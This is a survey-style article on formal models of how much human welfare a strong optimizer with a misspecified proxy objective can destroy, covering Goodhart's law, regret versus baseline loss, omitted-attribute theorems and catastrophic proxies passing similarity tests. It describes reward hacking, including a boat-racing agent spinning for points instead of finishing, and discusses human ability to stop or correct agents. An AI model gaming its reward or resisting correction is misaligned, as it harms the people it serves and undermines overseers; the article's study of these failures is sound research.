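# Formal models of how much human welfare a stronger optimizer with a mismatched objective can destroy

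## What the models measure: welfare, baseline, proxy and optimizer strength

An artificial agent that acts on people's behalf needs an objective, which is a rule for scoring outcomes. Its designers rarely manage to write down everything they care about, so the score differs from how good the outcome is for humans. Researchers, mostly in AI safety, have built mathematical models of how much human welfare can be lost to this difference when the agent is very good at raising its score. The loss is unlimited in some of these models, while in others it has a computable limit that depends on how wrong the objective is, how far the agent strays from familiar behaviour, or what humans can withhold from it. The results look contradictory partly because the models define loss differently.

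### Where the question comes from

The usual illustration of a mismatched objective is King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and starved when his food did. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) opens with this story and attributes the problem to an incomplete wish, since Midas wanted other things besides gold and left them out.

In a 1975 talk on monetary targeting at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference, the economist Charles Goodhart made what he called a throwaway remark, as the think tank Radix UK's *Goodhart’s Law and the multiple covid cock-ups* recounts. He suggested that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." The remark became Goodhart's law, which people now mostly cite in a broader form, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target.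 Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, point out that the law covers several distinct ways optimizing a metric can go wrong, so citing it does not by itself explain a failure.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that a system optimizing a function of *n* variables, with an objective that depends on only *k* of them, will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. If humans care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want." Russell offered this as an observation, without proof, and the later theorems are largely attempts to establish when it is true.

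A second source of these models is the economics of contracts. A complete contract would specify what an agent receives for every action in every state of the world, and it would align the agent perfectly with the person who hired it, but nobody writes such contracts. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) lists the reasons economists give for these gaps (drafters cannot foresee every circumstance, thinking and drafting take effort, courts cannot verify some facts) and finds a counterpart for most of them in the design of reward functions, the scoring rules used to train AI systems. In one example, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to spin in circles around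 the point-scoring targets and never finished the race. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, where a complete contract would have to specify the right reward for every pairing of a prompt with a response, which is impossible because there are far too many possible responses.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge a weakness in the analogy between an AI and an employee. An employee has his own interests, whereas the designer sets the AI's goal, so the relationship seems cooperative from the start. They reply that any divergence between the stated reward and human values puts the two sides in a strategic game, in which each pursues its own objective even at the other's expense. They also take from economics the view that misspecification is routine and largely unavoidable, so the useful question is how to design well despite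 it. Answering that question requires knowing how much harm misspecification does.

### Welfare, proxy, policy and strength

Every model starts from a function, true welfare or *U*, that scores how good an outcome is for humans. The agent does not have *U* in full, so it optimizes a different function, called the proxy objective or proxy. The models differ considerably in how the proxy can deviate from *U*. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the proxy depends on only some of the attributes that *U* depends on. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, calls this a subset proxy and describes two other kinds. A proxy may include all the right attributes but give them the wrong weights, as when someone cares about a weighted sum of two goods and the proxy simply adds them up. A proxy may also track something that nobody values in itself, because it usually accompanies what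 people do value. A theorem about one kind of proxy may not hold for another.

*U* is an idealization. It presupposes some correct way of trading one person's well-being against another's, a difficulty Neth explicitly sets aside. The models can set it aside because they assume only that *U* exists and has certain general properties, and do not require anyone to write it down.

In many of the models, the agent chooses a policy, which assigns a probability to each available action in each state of the world. A policy's value is the total reward it earns on average, with later rewards discounted. (At a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 10.) A policy can be valued by the proxy or by true welfare, and the models study the gap between these two values.

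Optimizer strength is how far the agent can move the world, or its own behaviour, towards high values of the proxy. The models have no common unit for it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let strength grow with time. Their robot changes the world continuously, within resource limits, until the proxy approaches its highest attainable value, and they assume nothing about the path it takes.

Other models measure strength as distance from a base policy, a known way of behaving such as ordinary human conduct or a language model's behaviour before optimization. The distance is a divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. An agent with a small divergence mostly acts as the base policy would, but somewhat favours actions that score well. Staying close to the base policy therefore helps safety only to the extent that the base policy's behaviour is tolerable.

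### Regret and loss below baseline

Regret is the best achievable true welfare minus the true welfare the agent delivers. Loss below baseline is the baseline welfare minus the welfare the agent delivers. Suppose welfare is 60 before the agent acts, the best achievable level is 100, and the agent delivers 70. Regret is then 100 − 70 = 30. With the starting level as baseline, loss below baseline is 60 − 70 = −10, a gain of 10, even though welfare is still 30% below the best achievable level.

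Neth calls the same two quantities "ideal" and "actual" proxy loss and notes that the first is never smaller than the second. They differ by the distance from the baseline to the best achievable level, which is 40 in the example and does not depend on the agent. An agent guaranteed to do no worse than the baseline can therefore still have a regret of up to 40.

Regret is the relevant measure for a designer deciding whether to put more effort into finding out what people really value. In Neth's analysis, that effort is worthwhile if it uses up no more welfare than optimizing the proxy would forgo. Someone deciding whether to switch the agent on needs to know the loss below baseline.

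A toy example from Neth shows that whether an agent counts as destroying welfare can depend on the baseline. People value happiness *x* and beauty *y* equally, so *U* = *x* + *y*. Neither can fall below zero, and limited resources require that 2^*x* + 2^*y* be at most 20. Welfare is highest when both are about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. An agent told to maximize happiness alone ends with *x* at about 4.25 and *y* at zero. Its regret, the shortfall from the highest feasible welfare, is about 2.4 regardless of the starting point. If the world started at (3, 3), with a welfare of 6, the agent has reduced welfare by about 1.75. If it started at (2, 2), with a welfare of 4, the same agent has increased welfare by about 0.25.

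The baseline is a modeling choice, and it varies between models. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell compare welfare with its level in the initial state. Models built around a base policy compare it with the welfare that policy yields, and bargaining models use what each side gets without an agreement. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses two baselines, a "primordial" value close to zero and a much higher "contemporary" one. An outcome at the primordial level involves no loss relative to the first baseline, but a loss equal to the difference between the two relative to the second.

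### The scale of a loss

"A loss of 30" means little by itself because decision theory normally fixes a utility function only up to a positive affine transformation. If *U* represents what people value, so does *aU* + *b* for any positive *a* and any *b*, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit record the same temperatures. Multiplying the welfare numbers above by 10 and subtracting 500 changes the levels 60, 70 and 100 to 100, 200 and 500. This raises regret from 30 to 300, even though the outcomes are the same.

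Regret as a share of the full welfare range stays the same when the units change. If the worst possible outcome in the example has a welfare of 20, the range is 80 and the regret is 37.5% of it. In the new units, the worst outcome is −300 and the range is 800, and the regret is still 37.5% of the range.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) builds this scaling into its definition of a trustworthy distance between two reward functions. If the proxy ranks a new policy at least as high as the old one, the true value lost by switching must be at most a constant times the distance between the proxy and the true reward, times the range of true value from the worst policy to the best. With a constant of 2 and a distance of 0.05, the switch loses at most a tenth of that range. Distances that don't correct for the scale of the reward functions can be badly misleading. They place a reward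 function far from a large multiple of itself, even though the two rank all policies identically. They also place a tiny reward function close to its own negative, which ranks all policies in the opposite order.

Welfare loss expressed as a share of the feasible range still depends on the shape of *U*. Neth passes the welfare of the toy case through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps all numbers into the interval from 0 to 1. The ranking of outcomes stays the same and the agent ends in the same corner, but its regret falls from about 36% of the range of feasible welfare to under 3%. The two welfare functions differ in how much better one outcome is than another, and therefore in which gambles people should accept. Reporting a percentage requires an assumption about those differences.

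Welfare can fall without limit only if *U* has no lower limit. The best-known theorem of arbitrarily large loss, by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, depends on a condition that Neth shows rules out every utility function with a lower limit. He thinks this condition is implausibly strong, since an agent can ruin things even when there is a limit to how bad they can get, and he adds that unbounded utilities cause problems in decisions under uncertainty. His objection weakens the claim that the loss is unbounded more than the case for concern. If human extinction is at the lower limit, losing the entire range of *U* is a finite loss but a total one. A proof that the loss cannot exceed that range therefore offers no protection, and a useful bound has to be much smaller.

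### Harm relative to a default

Researchers who define harm formally must also choose a baseline, though they call it by another name. On the most widely accepted philosophical account, an action harms a person if that person would have been better off had the agent not performed it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) turns this into a formula, in which harm is the amount by which the person's actual utility falls short of what some default action would have produced, or zero if there is no shortfall.

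The leading example in "Counterfactual Harm" is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments leave 80% of patients alive, so they have the same expected welfare, 30 percentage points above no treatment. Compared with no treatment, the first harms nobody, but the second harms the 10% of patients who die from it and would have recovered on their own. If loss is measured as the fall in average welfare below the baseline, the lives saved offset these deaths, so the loss can be zero or negative even when an agent harms many individuals.

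Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, object to using inaction as the default, because a doctor who treats no one would then harm no one. They instead use a default level of utility, set here at that of being cured, and a broader notion of causation that also compares each treatment with the other. They calculate harm figures of 16% and 20% for the two treatments.

A surgery example from Beckers and colleagues shows how much the verdict depends on the default. Medication keeps a patient stable, at a utility of 0.5. Surgery cures completely, for a utility of 1, but has a small probability, say 10%, of killing the patient, for a utility of 0. For a patient who regards anything short of full health as unacceptable, the default is 1. Medication then does a harm of 0.5 and surgery an expected harm of 0.1, so surgery is less harmful. A patient long used to the medication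 may have a default of 0.5. In that case medication does no harm and surgery does an expected harm of 0.05, so medication is less harmful. Beckers and colleagues also allow the default to be an interval, with harm below it, benefit above it and neither within it. In both medicine and models of AI, the default has to be chosen rather than calculated, so a reader who rejects a model's baseline can reject its verdict without finding an error in the proof.

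### Four kinds of claim

Results about mismatched objectives also differ in logical form, and it is easy to read a weak one as a strong one.

Some results show only that a bad proxy exists. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies an idealized form of training that guarantees that an agent's values meet some test of accuracy, and identifies conditions under which an agent with catastrophic values would still be deployed. Such a result refutes the claim that passing the test makes an agent safe, but it does not show how likely training is to produce catastrophic values.

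Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a much stronger claim, that under certain conditions every fixed objective that leaves out something people value is a bad proxy in a world of limited resources. The conditions matter because an omission alone does not guarantee a loss below baseline. In the toy case, the agent that started from (2, 2) ignored beauty entirely and still left people better off.

Upper bounds limit how large the loss can be, usually on average. An average loss of at most 10 is compatible with a 10% chance of losing 100, which matters when the bad outcome is irreversible. Bounds also depend on inputs that may be unknown. The guarantee of Skalse and colleagues, for example, depends on the distance between the proxy and the true reward, which nobody can compute exactly without the true reward.

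A claim of any of these forms may hold only in the limit of unlimited optimization. Cross and colleagues call a value function catastrophic if it is guaranteed to push expected human value below a given threshold "in the limit of optimizing power", and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem also concerns the limit of an endless process of improvement. Neth stresses that nothing follows about speed without an assumption about the path the agent takes. True welfare may rise for a long time before it falls, or it may fall from the first step. He still considers long-run results a sensible place to begin, because it would be foolish to hope that we are all dead before proxies fail. But an actual agent has finite strength, and its operators cannot determine from a limit theorem alone whether welfare is still rising.

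## An objective that leaves out part of what people value

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the designer's only mistake is leaving out some of what people value. People care about *L* attributes of the world, but the designer can write a proxy objective that covers only *J* of them, with *J* smaller than *L*. More of any of those *J* attributes is better for people and also raises the proxy.

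A state of the world is a list of *L* numbers, one per attribute. True welfare *U* rises whenever any attribute rises and the others stay the same. Resources are limited, so the agent can reach a state *s* only if a cost function *C*(*s*) is at most zero. *C* also rises with every attribute, so more of any attribute uses more resources. Each attribute *i* has a lower bound *b*_*i*. The proxy can be any function that depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of them. All three functions are continuous. The agent may take any path within these limits towards the highest feasible value of the proxy.

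Neth's toy case is the smallest example, with *L* = 2 and *J* = 1. Welfare is happiness *x* plus beauty *y*, and the proxy is happiness alone. The resource limit is 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20, so each additional unit of happiness or beauty uses twice as much of the resource as the one before.

### Why the omitted attributes fall to their minimum

In their first theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the agent's path settles at some state, every unmentioned attribute is at its lower bound there. Suppose instead that the agent settles at a state where an unmentioned attribute *k* is above its minimum. Lowering *k* slightly doesn't change the proxy, which ignores *k*, but it reduces the cost *C*, which rises with every attribute. This frees resources, and since *C* is continuous, the agent can use them to slightly increase an attribute the proxy does mention. The new state is feasible and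 has a higher proxy value, so the agent had not reached the highest feasible proxy value, which contradicts the assumption that it had settled.

In the toy case, the state (4, 2) uses all the resources, since 16 + 4 = 20, and gives a welfare of 6. Lowering beauty from 2 to 1 frees 2 units of resources, which lets happiness rise from 4 to log₂ 18, or about 4.17. Welfare falls by about 0.83, but the agent makes the change anyway because its objective leaves out beauty. It then lowers beauty from 1 to 0, which raises happiness by only another 0.08, and stops near (4.25, 0) because beauty cannot go any lower.

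The proof relies on the *proxy* rising with the attributes it includes, but not on *U* rising with them. Neth points out that the theorem therefore also covers a proxy that people do not value in itself. Suppose they care only about *x*, and the agent maximizes *y* because the two are usually correlated. The agent then drives *x* to its minimum, and the correlation disappears.

The proof depends heavily on the cost function. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, wrote that the assumptions of strict increase "are doing a lot of work". If *C* rises with every attribute, cutting any attribute frees resources for the others, and the agent never needs an unmentioned attribute to raise a mentioned one. A small change to the toy case removes this property. Suppose people cannot be happy in ugly surroundings, so that happiness can never exceed beauty by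 more than 1. The agent that maximizes happiness still gives beauty no weight, but it now has to supply beauty to get happiness. It ends near (3.74, 2.74), with a welfare of 6.47, when the best achievable is 6.64.

Many real proxies have this kind of protection, at least for a time. A company that maximizes revenue has to keep its customers alive and able to pay. The protection lasts only as long as the agent has no easier way to increase the proxy, and a stronger optimizer is more likely to find one. The theorem therefore applies better to an agent that no longer depends on what people value than to one that still does.

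### When the loss has no limit

Theorem 1 does not show that anyone ends up worse off. Neth gives a case in which leaving out an attribute does no harm. Welfare is *x* + 2*y*, the resource limit is 2^(*x*+3) + 2^*y* ≤ 20, neither attribute can fall below zero, and the agent maximizes only *y*. It ends near (0, 3.58), which is also the best feasible state for people, because the resources needed to raise *x* add more welfare when used for *y*.

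The second theorem gives a condition, called compactness, under which harm is certain. For every welfare level *u*, the states that stay within the resource limit and give people welfare of at least *u* must form a compact set, which here means a closed set of limited extent. Moving far enough in any direction therefore either exceeds the resource limit or takes welfare below *u*. The condition ignores the lower bounds. The toy case meets it because neither attribute can exceed log₂ 20, about 4.32, so neither can fall below *u* − 4.32 without taking welfare below *u*.

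If compactness holds, then for any welfare level *u*, any proxy and any attribute *k* that the proxy omits, there is a threshold for the lower bound of *k*. If the lower bound is below that threshold, the agent ends with a welfare of *u* or less, whatever path it takes.

The proof is easiest to follow in the toy case with *u* set to 0. A continuous function reaches a maximum on a compact set, so one of the affordable states with welfare of at least 0 has the most happiness, at about (4.318, −4.318). If the agent lowers beauty a little further, happiness can rise above 4.318, and every affordable state with that much happiness has welfare below 0. An agent that maximizes happiness must eventually pass this point and stay beyond it, leaving welfare below 0. Only a lower bound that keeps beauty from falling past −4.318 can prevent this.

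The effect of the lower bound on beauty in the toy case is as follows.

| Lowest possible beauty | Final happiness | Final welfare | Loss from (3, 3) | Loss from (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 | 1.75 | −0.25 (a gain) |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 | 11.68 | 9.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 | 101.68 | 99.68 |

When the lowest possible beauty drops from 0 to −10, the agent gains 0.07 in happiness and people lose 10 in beauty. As the bound drops further, the loss grows by almost the same amount. The loss is therefore "arbitrarily large" only across a series of worlds with lower and lower bounds, and it is limited in each one. If beauty cannot fall below −10, even an agent of unlimited strength that maximizes happiness leaves human welfare at −5.68.

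Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a converse. Where compactness fails, they construct a proxy and a path along which the proxy rises as high as it can while welfare keeps returning to some fixed level. Neth's illustration has the resource limit *x* + *y* ≤ 5, welfare *x* + 2*y* and proxy *y*. The agent trades *x* for *y* one for one, and every trade helps people because they value *y* twice as much. With a lower bound of 0 on *x*, welfare ends at 10, and with a lower bound of −10 it ends at 20. An agent told to maximize *x* instead makes the opposite trades, and with a lower bound of −10 on *y*, welfare ends at −5. Without compactness, then, harm is no longer certain for every incomplete proxy, but a particular proxy can still do unlimited damage.

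Diminishing returns make compactness likely. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as the extra welfare from a little more of it, divided by the extra cost. They prove that compactness holds under three conditions. Each attribute's sensitivity must never rise as the attribute grows and must approach zero. Welfare and cost must each be a sum of separate terms, one per attribute. The cost of a little more of any attribute must never fall below some positive amount. The toy case fails the third condition, because adding beauty costs almost nothing when there is very little of it, but it still satisfies compactness. In Neth's linear example, sensitivities never change, so the trades that help people at the start keep helping them forever.

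Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also apply the model to a system that recommends content to users. Welfare is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and limited screen space. The designers put the first two in the proxy because they are easier to measure. In the simulation, welfare rises at first, levels off and then drops below its starting value. The final result is the same whichever two attributes the designers choose.

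They say this example meets the conditions of their second theorem, but it meets them only in part. A sum of squares rises with an attribute only while the attribute is positive. Below zero, cutting diversity further uses more resources, so an agent that weights revenue and engagement equally stops at zero for the other two attributes. It ends with about 7.07 each of revenue and engagement, which gives a welfare of about 14.1, compared with a maximum of 20. A system that started at (2, 2, 6, 6), with a welfare of 16, would lose about 1.9. Welfare can therefore fall below its starting level in this example, but the loss cannot become arbitrarily large, however low the designer sets the lower bounds.

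### Neth's objections and his replacement conditions

One of Neth's two objections to compactness is that it proves too little about any actual world, since the theorem covers only what would happen if lower bounds were low. In the toy case, a lower bound of zero is enough to turn the loss from (2, 2) into a gain.

The other objection, that compactness excludes every welfare function with a lower limit, follows from the definition. If welfare can never be less than some number *u*, every feasible state has a welfare of at least *u*, so the set that has to be compact is the entire feasible region. That region isn't compact, because having less of everything always uses fewer resources and the region therefore extends downward forever.

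He proposes two conditions in place of compactness. Minimal Balance requires that in every feasible state where *U* is highest, at least one unmentioned attribute is above its minimum. By Theorem 1, the agent pushes every unmentioned attribute to its minimum, so it cannot end in the best state, and regret is positive. Actual Balance requires that some unmentioned attribute is above its minimum in the starting state, and that its fall to the minimum would leave people worse off than they were at the start, whatever happened to the other attributes. By Theorem 1, the agent must then cause a loss below baseline.

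Minimal Balance holds in the toy case wherever the agent starts, because the best state has equal amounts of happiness and beauty. Whether Actual Balance holds depends on the starting state and the lower bound on beauty. With a lower bound of 0, the best state without any beauty has a welfare of 4.25, so the condition holds at (3, 3), where welfare is 6, but fails at (2, 2), where welfare is 4. If the lower bound were just below −0.26, Actual Balance would also hold at (2, 2), and the agent would leave people worse off instead of slightly better off.

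Neither condition needs welfare to be unbounded. Actual Balance still holds after any change to *U* that preserves the ranking of states, and Minimal Balance still holds after any change that keeps the same states at the top. Both therefore require much less agreement about how to measure welfare than compactness does. Neth supports Minimal Balance by analogy to bargaining: if each attribute were a person negotiating over shared resources, a good settlement would not leave everyone who lacked a representative with nothing. Actual Balance rests on the more conservative idea that some things are already right in the world today, including things nobody measures.

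Given Theorem 1, assuming Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion. The condition is still useful because it identifies what to check in a particular case, which is whether the complete collapse of some unmeasured good would outweigh every feasible improvement in everything else. It plainly would for breathable air, but it may well not for the variety of content on a website.

Much of the original result survives these objections. Theorem 1 holds wherever attributes compete for resources and the agent has enough control to drive the unmentioned ones to their minimums. Combined with Actual Balance, it implies that welfare ends below its baseline, without assuming compactness. Actual Balance does not determine the size of the loss. On the sigmoid scale, where welfare in the toy case lies between 0 and 1, the agent that starts from (3, 3) lowers welfare by only about 0.012 when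 beauty cannot fall below 0. When beauty can fall to −10, the loss is 0.994, nearly the entire scale. A lower limit on welfare therefore rules out an unlimited loss, but the loss can still be almost total, depending on how far the unmentioned attributes can fall.

### A related model with a floor at zero

In labour economics, Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that when an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks, the worker shifts effort towards those. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies this to AI systems. In its model, an agent divides a fixed budget of effort between several dimensions of quality, and the evaluation measures only some of them. The model assumes that no dimension can fall below zero quality. It also assumes that the agent is partly aligned, so its behaviour follows the evaluation with weight λ and the designer's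 true objective with weight 1 − λ.

They prove that unmeasured dimensions never receive more effort than they should, and that total welfare is lower than the best achievable. This establishes regret, but not a loss below baseline. Suppose there are two equally important dimensions, quality in each is the square root of the effort spent, and the evaluation measures only one of them. An ideal agent splits its effort equally. With λ at 0.5, the agent puts 80% of its effort into the measured dimension, and welfare is 5% below the best achievable. With λ at 0.9, it puts in 99%, and the shortfall is 23%. Even as λ approaches 1, the shortfall cannot exceed 29%, because the agent can at worst put no effort into the other dimension.

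The two models make different assumptions about what an agent can do to the things it ignores. An agent that can only withhold effort does limited damage, but one that can consume what already exists, as when it clears a forest for its timber, can leave people much worse off than they were at the start. Which model applies depends on what the agent is able to do.

Wang and Huang argue that omissions will become more common as agents get more tools. When an agent can combine tools, each tool adds a dimension of quality, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If all pairs interact, 10 tools give at least 55 dimensions and 100 tools give at least 5,050. An evaluation that measures five dimensions per tool would cover 50 of the 55 but only 500 of the 5,050. The argument assumes that spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. The count also isn't weighted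 by how much each dimension matters.

### Holding the rest of the world still

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer several remedies, all of which require compactness, a concave *U* and a convex *C*. The last two conditions mean, roughly, that each further increase in an attribute adds less benefit and more cost than the one before.

The simplest remedy is an agent that cannot change the unmentioned attributes. The designer gives it *U* with those attributes fixed at their starting values as its proxy. The proxy then equals true welfare in every state the agent can reach, so increasing the proxy also increases welfare. From (3, 3) in the toy case, with beauty held at 3, happiness rises to 3.58 and welfare to 6.58, close to the maximum of 6.64. From (2, 2), happiness rises to 4 and welfare to 6.

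The designer has to stop the agent from changing a large set of attributes that nobody has listed, which is difficult. Penalties on an agent's overall impact, some of them learned, are meant to do this without a list. Freezing attributes can also be the wrong goal when they change without the agent's involvement. Another reviewer for NeurIPS gave the example of a growing tree whose height is not in the proxy. An agent required to keep the height constant would have to keep cutting the tree.

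### Revising the proxy as the agent works

The other approach lets people intervene at regular intervals. Each time, they see what the agent has done so far and can keep the proxy, replace it, or switch the agent off.

Intervention alone does not guarantee a gain, because the agent might raise a mentioned attribute very slowly while an unmentioned one collapses. If happiness rises at a rate of 0.01 and beauty falls at a rate of 100, then after 0.1 units of time happiness has risen by 0.001 and beauty has fallen by 10. The model allows this because the proxy has gone up. The maxmin solution, which makes the worst case as good as possible, is therefore to switch the agent off immediately and accept a gain of zero.

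To get a better guarantee, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume an efficient robot. It never moves to a state if some other feasible state scores at least as well on the proxy, changes no attribute by more, and changes at least one by less. *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), the supplement to their paper, explains that the robot may lower an unmentioned attribute as a side effect, but never needlessly. This rules out the collapse of beauty in exchange for almost nothing.

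If people then build the proxy from the *J* attributes with the highest sensitivities, an efficient robot that raises the proxy also raises welfare as long as it stays near its starting state, because it moves resources from attributes where they do little good to attributes where they do more. At (4, 2) in the toy case, a unit of resources adds four times as much welfare when used for beauty as when used for happiness, so the right proxy is now beauty. As the robot raises beauty to 3, happiness falls to 3.58 and welfare climbs from 6 to 6.58. Welfare peaks when both are at 3.32. If the robot continues, welfare drops back to 6 at (2, 4) and falls rapidly after that.

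The guarantee therefore requires that the robot move slowly enough to stay, between two interventions, in the region where the current proxy works. If beauty rises by at most 0.5 between checks, people see welfare rise from 6 to 6.34, 6.58 and then 6.62. At that last check beauty has reached 3.5 and happiness has become the more sensitive attribute, so they switch the proxy. If beauty instead rises by 2.2 before the first check, the world is already at about (0.70, 4.2) and welfare has fallen to 4.9.

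These steps guarantee improvement but not the best outcome. To reach the optimum, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell combine the two approaches. At each step the proxy covers only the most sensitive and the least sensitive attribute, and the agent holds all the others fixed. Starting from (2, 2, 6, 6), the recommender reaches the optimum in four rounds. The agent first optimizes revenue and diversity together, which brings both to 5.48 and raises welfare from 16 to 18.95. It then optimizes engagement and well-being, which brings both to 4.47 and welfare to 19.90. Two more rounds, each pairing a higher attribute with a lower one, bring all four attributes to 5 and welfare to its maximum of 20.

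The guarantee holds only if people know the sensitivity of every attribute in every state they pass through, which requires knowing both *U* and *C*. The reviewer who raised the example of the tree objected that people with access to *U* could make it the objective. Neth similarly argues that people must be able to measure every attribute, because different attributes enter the proxy at different times, but they use proxies because they can't measure them all. The weaker lesson that revising an objective can help requires less knowledge, but it comes without a proof.

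Neth suggests a less demanding procedure, which he calls chill optimization. People build the best proxy they can, let the agent optimize it, stop it as soon as they notice that things are getting worse, and then try to build a better proxy. They only need to know whether welfare is rising or falling. An efficient agent told to maximize happiness from (3, 3) would first use up the spare resources and raise welfare to 6.58. It would then start giving up beauty, and people would stop it.

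This procedure does not guarantee the best outcome or even any improvement, because welfare may fall from the first step. It can also be hard to tell whether the agent is raising or lowering welfare. Its harm may appear only after a delay, and a natural disaster or someone else's actions may lower welfare while the agent is helping. People must also still be able to stop the agent when they decide to. Similarly, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantees for a revised proxy hold only if the robot does not interfere with people's ability to change its objective.

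## An objective that passed a one-time similarity test

People can revise a proxy as the agent works only if they keep control of the agent. Cross and colleagues study what happens if people have only one chance to get the proxy right. In their model, researchers train an agent until its proxy is provably similar to true welfare in some specified sense, then let it optimize the world without further correction. The proxy doesn't have to leave out anything people value. The test is stricter than real ones because its guarantee covers the whole set of possible states.

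### Optimizers and catastrophic proxies

The agent in this model shifts probability between states of the world. Before the agent acts, every state has some chance of occurring. An optimizer is any rule that turns this starting distribution, a proxy *V* and a strength *k* into a new distribution, provided it meets certain conditions. At *k* = 0 the distribution stays the same. As *k* rises, the average value of the proxy never falls. As *k* grows without limit, the average approaches the proxy's highest attainable value, and nearly all the probability moves to states with proxy values close to that maximum.

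The standard example is the Boltzmann optimizer. It multiplies each state's starting probability by e^(*kV*), where *k* is the optimizer's strength and *V* is the state's proxy value, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If one state scores 0.1 higher than another, a strength of 10 multiplies its odds relative to the other state by about 2.7, and a strength of 50 by about 148.

Cross and colleagues call a proxy η-catastrophic if, for every starting distribution and every optimizer, average true welfare ends up at or below η as the optimizer's strength grows without limit. If η is the lowest welfare of any possible state, they call the proxy catastrophic.

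Regret in the limit is therefore at least sup *U* − η, where sup *U* is the highest welfare that any state reaches or approaches. If sup *U* is 0.9 and η is 0.2, regret is at least 0.7. This difference is the minimum regret, because welfare can end anywhere below η, although Cross and colleagues call it the maximum. If η is set to the welfare people start with, an η-catastrophic proxy leaves them no better off, and possibly much worse off.

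The definition is strong because it requires the result for every optimizer. Suppose a proxy gives its top score to two states, one excellent and one terrible. Some optimizers move all the probability to the excellent state and others move it all to the terrible one, so the proxy is not η-catastrophic for any η below the excellent state's welfare. A proof that a catastrophic proxy can pass a test is therefore especially worrying, since no choice of optimizer would prevent the catastrophe. Even a test that provably excludes every catastrophic proxy may still let through proxies that lead to disaster under some optimizers.

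### A finite number of states

In the simplest version, the world has a finite number of states, and *U* and the proxy share a scale from 0 (the worst imaginable) to 1 (the best imaginable). A proxy passes the test if it differs from *U* on at most a fraction β of the states.

Cross and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that controls two railway switches as two trains approach a junction. Turning slows a train down, so people want both trains to go straight. If both turn, they crash.

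| Outcome | True welfare | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The proxy is wrong about one state in four, so it passes the similarity test if β is at least 0.25. With a Boltzmann optimizer and equal starting probabilities, the chance of a crash rises from 25% to 70% at a strength of 10 and to over 99% at a strength of 50. Average welfare falls from 0.5 to 0.26 and then to less than 0.01.

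The same construction works in any finite world where people value some states more than others but rate none of them as perfect. Raising the proxy value of the worst state to 1 makes it the proxy's single highest-valued state, and the proxy disagrees with *U* only there. The test excludes such a proxy only if β is smaller than one divided by the number of states, and then only *U* itself passes. Ten switches have 1,024 possible settings, so the test would have to limit disagreement to less than 0.1% of them.

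When some states are perfect, the test can allow more disagreement and still rule out catastrophic proxies. If people rated two trains going straight at 1.0, a proxy that also gave the crash 1.0 would only create a tie, since no score can exceed 1. A catastrophic proxy would also have to lower the score of the perfect state. That makes two disagreements, so β would have to be at least 0.5. In general, if *U* takes at least three different values, a catastrophic proxy can pass only if β is at least the number of perfect states plus one, divided by the total number of states.

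This protection has two limits. By definition, a tie between the perfect outcome and the crash does not count as catastrophic, but a Boltzmann optimizer that starts from equal probabilities still ends with a 50% chance of a crash. The protection also depends on the upper limit of the scale. If the proxy could give the crash a score of 2, one disagreement would again be enough, however many perfect states there were.

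### A thin spike at the worst state

Most quantities in the world vary continuously, and requiring two functions to agree exactly is too strict. Cross and colleagues therefore also consider a world whose states are points in an *n*-dimensional cube, with one dimension for each degree of freedom. *U* and the proxy are continuous, and each reaches 0 and 1 somewhere. Researchers draw states at random from a probability density. A proxy passes if the probability that it differs from *U* by more than a tolerance α is less than β.

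For every *U* and every positive α and β, however small, some catastrophic proxy passes the test. The construction starts with a copy of *U* and trims its extremes slightly, so that no state scores quite as high as 1 or as low as 0. It then adds a narrow spike that rises to 1 at a state where *U* is 0. A second narrow spike points downwards somewhere else so that the proxy still reaches 0. Trimming changes the proxy by less than α, so only the spikes can violate the tolerance, and they can be made so narrow that their total probability is below β. The proxy is now highest at the worst state for people, and every optimizer eventually moves the probability there.

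Suppose the states are the numbers from 0 to 1, *U* is *x*, and researchers sample states uniformly. A proxy passes their test if it differs from *U* by more than 0.02 with a probability of less than 1%. The proxy here is a copy of *U* trimmed to values between 0.01 and 0.99, with an upward spike from *x* = 0 to 0.003 and a downward spike from *x* = 0.497 to 0.503. The spikes cover only 0.9% of the line, so the proxy passes. The proxy is highest at *x* = 0, where welfare is zero.

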